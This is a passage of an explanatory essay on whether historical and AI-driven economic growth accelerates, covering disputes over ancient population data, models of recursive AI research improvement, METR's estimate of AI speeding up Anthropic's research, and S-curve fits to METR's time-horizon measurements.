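Garfinkel therefore fitted the equation only to population figures up to 1700. He estimated that the exponent B was between about −0.2 and 0.5, where 0 means exponential growth and 1 means a growth rate proportional to population size. This range excludes 1 but not 0. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B came out above 0, but mainly because of one data point, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He considers the regression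 weak evidence either way, and concludes that we know little about growth before modern times.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel's post, agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very unreliable, but thought Garfinkel had set aside too much of history. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled about nine times in the 11,800 years before 1820 and between six and seven times in the two centuries after. If growth tends to change after a certain number of doublings, rather than a certain number of years, the two centuries after 1820 contain over 40% of the evidence. Garfinkel answered that the right data depend on the question. A forecaster extending a trend has no reason to discard the modern figures, but those figures can't help decide between explanations of the industrial revolution, since every explanation was designed to account for them.

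Christiano also preferred to compare widely spaced dates, because a regression on many short intervals is sensitive to noise. If population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But he conceded that this argument depends on the population in year 0. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the implied earlier growth is about hundredfold, which is much easier to believe.

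### What radiocarbon dating adds

Archaeologists also estimate past populations by counting charcoal, bones and other remains, which they date by the decay of radioactive carbon. More people leave more remains, so if a region has many from one period and few from another, more people probably lived there in the first. Researchers have to correct for the loss of older remains and for changes in what people left behind.

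In the regional studies Garfinkel collected, population often rises sharply over a limited period and then stays roughly level or falls. The studies usually attribute the rise to intensive farming, which reached different regions at different times. This pattern looks more like a series of local jumps than a steady increase in the worldwide growth rate. It also suggests that, averaged over several thousand years, early farming populations may have grown about as fast as later ones.

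However, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than North American foraging societies of the same period. If so, farming didn't bring the jump in growth that Hanson's model requires. A genetic study that Newberry cites did find a fivefold increase in growth with the invention of agriculture, but Newberry considers such methods too crude for estimating world population.

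Christiano doubts that radiocarbon can measure changes in growth when people are also changing how they live. A village that builds houses and stores grain might leave more remains per person than a band of foragers, which would look like population growth. He also noticed that the supposed turning points came at different times in different regions, and that random variation around a smooth trend can produce similar curves. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for settling this dispute. The data make a smooth worldwide acceleration somewhat less likely but don't clearly support Hanson's three eras.

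### Roodman's reply

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 gives a hyperbola. Roodman's own estimate for output was 0.55, so rejecting Kremer's value of 1 does not rule out Roodman's curve. Garfinkel accepted this and suggested counting the data as consistent with the hypothesis if the estimate of B is not significantly below 0.5. The top of Garfinkel's interval is about 0.5, so his regression can barely distinguish Roodman's hyperbola from exponential growth.

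Roodman's other complaint was that people on both sides said a curve "fits" without stating what kind of errors they would accept. Any curve fits if any errors are allowed. Someone might fit an S-curve that levels off in 1950 and treat all the growth since then as error. But those errors would all be positive, whereas errors from a correct model should show no such pattern. A fair comparison therefore needs an explicit model of the errors, which Kremer had and Hanson did not.

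Roodman applied this standard to his own model. When he tested it against later output, the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile of its predictions. He put the probability of a departure as large as the one in 1820 at about 0.1, which alone would be weak evidence against the model. But if the model were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of three results in a row above the 90th percentile anywhere among the 14 test dates.

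Roodman's model gives better evidence for a break in the nineteenth century than Garfinkel's regression does. Roodman says growth may well accelerate in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that no more will come. He still sees a gap in the theory of these episodes, because nobody has written simple equations in which the state of the economy determines when the next one starts.

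### The cost of extra parameters

Christiano argues that a model of separate jumps has an unfair advantage. A sum of three exponentials has six adjustable numbers, a size and a growth rate for each, while a plain hyperbola has three. A model with more of them will usually fit better, even if it is wrong.

In probability theory, this flexibility counts against the model. Suppose each of the three extra numbers could plausibly take ten different values. That makes 1,000 versions of the model, and a forecaster must divide their belief in the model among them before looking at the data. If only one version fits, it has to make the data about 1,000 times more probable than the hyperbola does just for the data to support both models equally.

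Hanson's four exponentials fitted his output series much better than his best hyperbola did, with an average error of only 1.8%. But the four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers. The series also depends on population figures that could be wrong by 75%, so such a close fit is mostly a fit to the compilers' guesses.

Christiano adds that a sum of three exponentials fits the period after 1500 badly, even though that period has the best data. Garfinkel replies that a real transition needn't look like one, especially in a world total, because industry spread unevenly. Maize and potatoes from the Americas probably also raised Old World populations after 1500, but a one-off event like that is weak evidence about any long-run law.

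Garfinkel takes jumps seriously mainly because of economic history, rather than curves fitted to growth data. Nomadic foragers can't accumulate much equipment. Farming economies depended on plants and muscle for nearly all their energy, and most of their people were poor and uneducated. Industrial economies differ in so many ways that he finds it easy to believe they grow by different rules. Christiano answers that if many separate things changed, growth should have changed gradually, unless something made them change together. The historian Robert Allen's account of England offers one possible explanation, in which growing trade raised wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal powered them. Several changes could have triggered one another in this way, though Garfinkel admits that such stories are never fully satisfying.

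### Yakovenko's refit

A recent analysis combines a slow early acceleration with a later break. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population from 10,000 BC to 2023 with the equation

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

where N is population and T and C are constants. When N is small, the first term dominates and growth is exponential. As N rises, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic.

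No single pair of constants fits the whole period. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population grew almost exactly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then sped up gently, on a curve that would have reached infinity in AD 3130. Around 1693 the constants have to change. The table gives the growth rates that his two sets of constants imply for that year, when the world had about 580 million people.

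| | Earlier curve | Later curve |
|---|---|---|
| Constant part of yearly growth | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| Part that rises with population | 0.05% | 0.22% |
| Total | 0.09% | 0.39% |
| Date of infinity | 3130 | 2030 |

If the earlier curve had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people instead of more than 8 billion. The later curve comes close to von Foerster's date of 2026, but it describes only the past three centuries, not the past two thousand years.

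Yakovenko attributes the change of slope after 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. This explanation fits the timing poorly because, as Garfinkel points out, coal mattered little to the world economy before the nineteenth century. The early part of the fit also uses HYDE, and so largely depends on McEvedy and Jones. The evidence for the change of slope is much stronger than the evidence for the gentle acceleration before it.

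Since population can't become infinite, Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The world already has about 8.3 billion people and the number is still rising, so his maximum is probably too low. The United Nations expects the peak more than fifty years after 2030.

### What each answer means for forecasts

If growth sped up smoothly for twelve thousand years, the slowdown of the past fifty years could be a pause like earlier ones, and Roodman's dates around the middle of this century deserve some weight. If hyperbolic growth began only around 1700, as Yakovenko's fit suggests, the slowdown makes up a larger part of a much shorter record.

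Even if past growth sped up in separate jumps, another jump could follow. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps make at least one more over 50% likely. Laplace's rule, which Davidson adapted for AI, would give (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, if we treat hunting and farming as two eras that each ended in a jump. But this gives no date for the next one. Roodman pointed out that an endless series of jumps would also end in a singularity. A forecaster who rejects the hyperbola can therefore avoid that conclusion only by expecting the jumps to stop.

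Christiano's own reading of history is "maybe, maybe not", because he thinks each doubling of output brings a significant chance of acceleration, but decades of slowing growth have also made stagnation more likely. He mainly concludes that forecasters shouldn't assume the future will resemble the recent past, and should look at what is happening in technology. Karnofsky's essay *A note on historical economic growth* adds that economic models in which machines do all the research and production predict explosive growth whatever happened in antiquity, though a smooth acceleration in the past would support those models.

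### Evidence that could settle it

A reliable estimate of world population in year 1 would help a great deal in deciding whether growth accelerated before industry. A figure near 170 million would support acceleration, while one near 280 million would suggest steady growth from the start of farming to 1600. Christiano also accepts that the case for continuous acceleration would be much weaker if forager numbers did not grow at all before farming, rather than growing very slowly.

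He considers China's long population record the only one in Garfinkel's collection that should count as evidence by itself. He expects Roodman's model would fit it better than separate exponentials if both allowed for measurement error, but he had not tested this. More regional records of similar quality would show whether growth rates climbed gradually or rose and levelled off as farming methods changed. Researchers could also compare radiocarbon estimates with censuses where both exist, to learn how far to trust the estimates where there is no census.

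Guinnane believes better figures are possible. Historians could improve the estimate for Poland in 1400, for example, by consulting more published work or using archaeological methods. He partly blames the delay on economists, who can publish in leading journals using the atlas and so have little reason to do the slow work of replacing it.

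## Can AI restart the acceleration that falling birth rates ended?

Most writers on this subject agree that growth stopped accelerating because richer families began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. AI could restart the acceleration if it can do the inventors' work.

### How the loop broke

In a widely read 2019 post, the blogger Scott Alexander observed that for most of history the world economy took less and less time to double, but that this stopped around 1960. If the trend had continued, the doubling time would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. He argued that output stopped growing ever faster because the population, and with it the number of potential inventors, had stopped doing so.

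Machines made up for some of the missing people, since one tractor does the work of many farmhands, but tractors can't come up with ideas. Alexander argued that when societies began using their extra wealth to build machines instead of supporting more people, they kept getting richer but didn't produce ideas any faster. Rich countries did gain researchers by sending more people to university, but they can't do that indefinitely, and each new idea takes more research than the last.

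Alexander thought AI might restore the feedback loop by turning money into researchers. A company with more money could run more AI systems, which would find more ideas and so earn the company more money. He expected this to work even if the AI were not much smarter than people, as long as more money always bought more research.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the same explanation but dates the break to about 1880. The two dates fit different populations. Birth rates fell first in the rich countries, which did most of the research, while world population growth did not peak until 1968. Davidson's date fits the leading economies well, because their output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900. But something else, such as poorer countries catching up, would then have to explain the fast growth of world output after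 the Second World War.

### When AI research would speed itself up

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. If A is the level of technology and R is research effort, then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate each time technology doubles.

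As long as people do the research, the equation does not determine research effort, R. For technology to grow steadily, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology's growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that A measures how efficient AI software is. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

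growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If they are equal, growth is exponential. This is the general growth equation from the first section, with φ equal to 1 + λ − β.

The table shows how many months each doubling takes when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
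| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 6th | 2.1 | 12 | 68 |
| All six | 36 | 72 | 203 |

With β at 0.5, all the doublings together take no more than 41 months, so the formula reaches infinity at that point. With β at 1.5, the software takes almost 17 years to become 64 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion might not follow once a machine can design better machines, although Good had written that it "unquestionably" would. In the last column, AI does all of its own research and progress still slows down.

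The first column matters just as much, because ideas get harder to find there too. A sceptic has to show that diminishing returns are strong enough to outweigh the extra effort that better AI supplies.

### Adding an input that AI cannot replace

AI researchers also need to run experiments, which take computer chips, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Suppose research effort combines AI with a fixed input F, which could be chips for experiments or human judgement:

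R = A^s × F^(1 − s)

Here s is the weight of AI's contribution, between 0 and 1. The exponent in the growth equation changes from λ − β to sλ − β, so progress now speeds up only if

s × λ > β

The explosive case in the table requires s to be above one half. If s is 0.4, growth slows, with each doubling taking about 7% longer than the one before.

Even this formula is optimistic about AI's effect, because in it enough AI can always make up for a shortage of F. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a stricter case, in which training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Suppose each costs $50 million. If AI makes one process 10 times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million, and if AI makes it 100 times cheaper, the total falls to $50.5 million. The total can't fall below $50 million, because AI can't improve the other process. Progress therefore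 accelerates for a while and then stalls, which they call a "growth spurt".

Programming at AI companies may be an example. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined how the rest of an engineer's work limits the benefit of such a rise. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and code is useless without the other half of the work, then useful output can at most double, even if coding now takes no time. Engineers can now try out many more ideas, but some of these weren't worth coding when it took longer.

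Time is another limit, because a new AI has to be trained before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that AI can't reach infinite ability at a finite date unless the time needed to build each generation rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and far from gradual, without ability ever becoming infinite. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles ability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. Ability would be about 1,000 times higher after one year and 69 billion times higher after two.

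### Growth in the whole economy

AI that speeds up only AI research would not cause explosive growth (gross world product growing by more than 30% a year). AI and robots would also have to do most other work. If they did, growth could speed up even if new ideas came slowly.

At present, a business that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less. If the business could buy the workers too, twice as much capital would produce twice as much output. Then

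growth rate of capital = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

Suppose people invest 25% of output, every $3 of capital produces $1 a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by 3.3% a year without any new technology. If better technology doubles what each dollar of capital produces, growth rises to 11.7%, and if output per dollar of capital rises 4.2-fold, growth reaches 30%. Growth therefore keeps accelerating as long as technology improves at all. A high β only delays this acceleration, but it prevents the acceleration of AI software in the earlier table.

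Davidson's report assessed whether explosive growth could happen by 2100. One of his arguments applied the historical loop to AI systems instead of people. Another used economists' models of the past century's steady growth. When he changed these models so that capital could replace workers very effectively, they typically predicted explosive growth, for the reason just given.

He also made an argument that doesn't depend on a model. The growth rate of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He thought that roughly 120 years of steady growth was too short to rule out another such rise. The evidence for the first rise depends on the disputed ancient figures, but the second is well established.

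One objection he considered is that 30% growth is far outside anything the world has experienced. Another is that a few tasks may be hard to automate and hold back everything else. Experts on growth also disagreed with him. In the most thorough survey he could find, they expected output per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them gave at least a 90% chance that the average would stay below 5%.

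Davidson had good reasons not to treat the survey as decisive. Its organisers showed the experts growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, and did not mention advanced AI or ask about outcomes less than 10% likely. The experts rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also found stagnation highly plausible, because the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth falls.

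In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus reasoned that an economy heading for explosive growth should show signs of it beforehand. If computers can easily replace other inputs, computing should make up a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper. More of the income should also go to the owners of capital and less to workers, and productivity growth should be rising.

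Only two of Nordhaus's seven tests gave a positive result. Capital's share of income was rising, for instance, but so slowly that he put the crossing point about a century away or more. His data predate the spread of large language models, so economists would learn something by repeating the tests now. But a negative result would be weak evidence against an AI that could suddenly do most jobs, because the signs he looked for appear only once businesses have begun replacing workers on a large scale.

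In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive on their own. They considered explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but didn't think anyone could be highly confident of it. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical production would hold growth back, among other questions.

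Two years later they were more confident about growth. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they said they expected explosive growth but did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. Besiroglu said the phrase "intelligence explosion" was like calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion", when farming, transport, law and finance also changed. Their position makes sense if the feedback loop through the whole economy is strong but the one through AI research alone is weak.

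The economist Luis Garicano expects much less, although he thinks AI will probably matter as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he gives the example of cancer drugs. AI may invent any number of promising compounds, but each still has to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. This is the strict kind of bottleneck, which would limit growth until someone found a way to replace or shorten the trials, or a government relaxed the rules.

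### What METR found at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the research loop from inside Anthropic. Its researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI's results on many tests into one score.

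The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

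METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training computation faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raised that to 2 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR reasoned that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

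Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other companies develop AI faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes him as saying it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

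The estimate of a doubling also depends on METR's choices. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the test scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. An earlier Anthropic estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The period METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. The index also measures tasks that are easy to mark, and progress on those may overstate progress in general.

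Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought. But the estimate could be right even if the company's research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, since AI may help with only part of it. This would happen if people did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed.

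Some critics suspect that money explains more than METR allows. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee observes that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training doesn't fully answer this, because companies also use computers for experiments and to run AI assistants. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. That share can't rise 100-fold again unless it started at 0.01% or less. This source of extra research effort will therefore soon run out, and further growth will depend on better AI or more computers.

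METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Its researchers had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

### How strong the loop is

A doubled pace doesn't mean the loop can sustain itself. Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI makes research better and so leads to a further improvement of ℓ%. That leads to ℓ² %, then ℓ³ %, and so on, which adds up to

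1 + ℓ + ℓ² + … = 1 / (1 − ℓ)

If ℓ is one half, the sum is 2, so AI doubles the pace of progress, and the pace then stays there as long as spending and staff keep growing as before. The sum has no limit only if ℓ is 1 or more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at superintelligence within a year by assuming that the acceleration compounds. The acceleration can keep compounding only if ℓ stays at 1 or above.

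Cunningham and colleagues estimated ℓ in three steps. First, they estimated that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises an AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. Next, they used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that each extra point makes research about 9% more productive. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore adds about 0.6% to research effort. Finally, software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. Multiplying the three estimates gives an ℓ of about 0.6.

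For ℓ to reach 1, each point on the index would have to make research 15% more productive. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so research would have to become about twice as productive with each doubling. At 9% a point, it becomes only about 1.5 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

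The result could easily be wrong because it depends on how fast software has been improving, which researchers disagree widely about. The table shows the results of the same calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | ℓ |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.7 |
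| 10-fold | 1.2 |

Under the highest estimate, the loop is already above the threshold. But if research effort has grown more than threefold a year because companies now run so many AI assistants, every value of ℓ in the table is too high. METR (2026) describes the calculation as very loose and a first draft, and says an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to an ℓ between 0.1 and 0.2. He emphasises how little AI can do in research without help. In OpenAI's records for early 2026, its systems succeeded unaided on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, whereas Claude Mythos Preview reached it on METR's software tasks of up to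 three hours. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

Running more copies of an AI might make up for this, but Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the gains shrink very quickly. In the experiments he reviews, many agents working in parallel solve a large number of problems faster than a few agents do, but they are not much better at solving harder ones.

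The next table puts these estimates on one scale. The estimates in the METR rows are inferred from the pace METR measured, assuming AI's effect has fully built up. If the effect is still building up, the loop is stronger than those rows show.

| Estimate | ℓ | Pace compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1–0.2 | 1.1–1.25 |
| METR, lowest plausible pace, all due to AI | 0.2 | 1.3 |
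| METR, doubled pace, 80% due to AI | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Needed for a self-sustaining loop | 1 | no limit |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. An AI that never finishes a research task alone can still make the people who use it much faster. Engineers' reports and METR's measurements capture that help, but records of unaided work don't. Unaided work will matter more later, when there are too few people to supervise all the AI systems a company can run. But if METR is right that AI roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, the loop is already stronger than Naam calculated. His estimate could still be correct if the lower figures from METR's data are right, or if most of the acceleration had some other cause.

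Garicano and the economist Alex Imas looked instead at the cost of progress. They found that AI has been improving faster but that each unit of improvement has taken more research spending, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Using an economic model, they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the equation above, this means that β is greater than zero. That makes an explosion less likely, but to exclude one, they would need to show that β is larger than the gain from extra AI effort.

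Patel is much more optimistic about AI researchers. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI already works about ten times as fast as people and doesn't stop at night, so he expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a human.

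A 50-fold jump in effort would have a large effect even with a weak feedback loop. If 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency, software would end up 50 times as efficient as otherwise. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year, that brings forward about three and a half years of progress. A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the gain, and any feedback from the better software would increase it. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that improvements in software alone could keep progress accelerating.

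The companies could narrow this range by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what share of AI companies' research budgets goes to running AI. Without that data, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the recent acceleration came from better AI researchers, which would feed the loop, and how much came from paying for more of them.

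## Can anyone tell when a rising curve will bend?

Even if AI never speeds up its own development enough to cause an intelligence explosion, existing trends could make AI much more capable before they level off. Critics often answer that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. This is true of anything that has a limit, but it changes a forecast only if the critic can say roughly when the curve will bend, and the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about that.

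Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first double every year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 16 | 985 | 8,676 |

The lower curve is 5% below the higher one in year 6 and 18% below it in year 8. In a note on the limits of its time-horizon measurements, METR (2026) warns that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Such measurements couldn't distinguish the two curves in year 8, when the lower one is only two years from its turning point, where an S-curve reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper.

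The S-curve equation shows why. When the quantity has reached a given share of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen by that same share, so

ceiling = present size / fraction by which growth has slowed

On an S-curve, a time horizon of 12 hours implies a ceiling of 240 hours if growth has slowed by 5%, and 2,400 hours if it has slowed by 0.5%. Nobody can measure the growth of time horizons that precisely, since estimates of the doubling time range from about four to seven months. METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve partly for this reason and partly because it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

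The date of the bend varies much less than its height. A ceiling ten times higher takes only 3.3 more doublings to reach, which is 14 months if the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Anyone who knew the ceiling to within a factor of ten from some other source could therefore date the bend quite well.

### Bends that came and bends that didn't

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, collected examples of both in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976, and the record has stood since because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out the engines' limit, and a good economist the lack of demand, without fitting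 a curve to the record.

Forecasters of solar power had less success. The International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast that yearly additions would level off, but deployment kept growing at about the same rate. United Nations demographers have likewise kept expecting falling birth rates to level off in countries where they went on falling. If they are still making this mistake, world population will peak before the 2084 date they now project. Modis also forecast a ceiling of 72% for internet use, which Americans passed long ago.

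Alexander chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail, but they do show that people can predict a bend too early as easily as too late. The world population curve bent, although von Foerster's formula predicted that population would rise to infinity.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of S-curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. They estimate that the current wave grew fastest in about 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. But the number of systems measures how busy the field is, which is a poor guide to what the best system can do. They also favour S-curves because one fits the number of papers on language models better than an exponential does. However, an S-curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential,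 so the best S-curve can never fit worse than an exponential.

### An S-curve for time horizons

A more direct challenge uses METR's own data. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would turn only in the distant future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) analysed the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found a turning point of 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's publication.

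They also proposed a reason for the bend. In their second model, an AI's time horizon depends on two abilities:

time horizon = a × base ability × (1 + b × reasoning ability)

where a and b are constants. Base ability comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Reasoning ability comes from later training in working through problems step by step, which began in earnest with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and the model sets it to zero for earlier systems. Each ability follows its own S-curve. Because the two multiply, a new one can take off as the old one levels off, and the total can go on looking exponential. Once the last ability levels off, so does the total.

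Their fit put the turning point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrives. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect one.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives good evidence that the two abilities are distinct. It compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. The models were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

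Ge and colleagues offer their model as an alternative to METR's rather than a refutation, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too. They tested each curve only on the data they had fitted it to, their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's, and they have yet to show that the two abilities multiply together.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The S-curves appear to fit far better than METR's exponential. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that the errors are in minutes, as their size suggests.

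| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two abilities, each an S-curve | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two abilities, each an exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons rather than trying to make these errors small, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Suppose a curve gives exactly twice the right answer for GPT-2 and for o3. GPT-2's time horizon is about two seconds, so the curve misses it by about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues put o3's at around 110 minutes, so the curve misses it by around 110 minutes. The two errors are equal in logarithms, but the second is about 11 million times larger in squared minutes.

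The first five years of data therefore have almost no effect on a curve fitted to time horizons in minutes, which follows the models of 2024 and 2025. Those models' time horizons rise in roughly a straight line over so short a period, as the middle of an S-curve does. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two kinds of fit is unfair.

The last row of the table shows how much the fitting method matters. With b close to zero, a model built from two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's, so it could have matched METR's score. Its error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the AIs' successes and failures on individual tasks, then scored it on a different measure.

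Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a time horizon grows with its size. METR's range for Claude Mythos Preview was more than 40 hours wide, while the uncertainty for GPT-2 is no more than a few seconds. The S-curve's turning point depends on the recent models, which are also the hardest to measure. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where that year's best models fell.

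A fairer test would compare how well each curve predicts data that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes such a test on four measures of AI ability. Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of them that progress had sped up, because of reasoning models.

### Where the next models landed

An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point. The single S-curve turns in June 2025, seven weeks after o3 came out, so it must level off somewhere around four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, had already passed that with a time horizon of about five hours, but it is not among the paper's 15 models. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

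The model with two abilities took a little longer to fail. It roughly followed METR's original exponential, which implied about five hours for February 2026, so both were far too low. A METR researcher who didn't rely on a curve also forecast too little progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts how the researcher's forecasts for the whole of 2026, made on 14 January, looked much too cautious within weeks.

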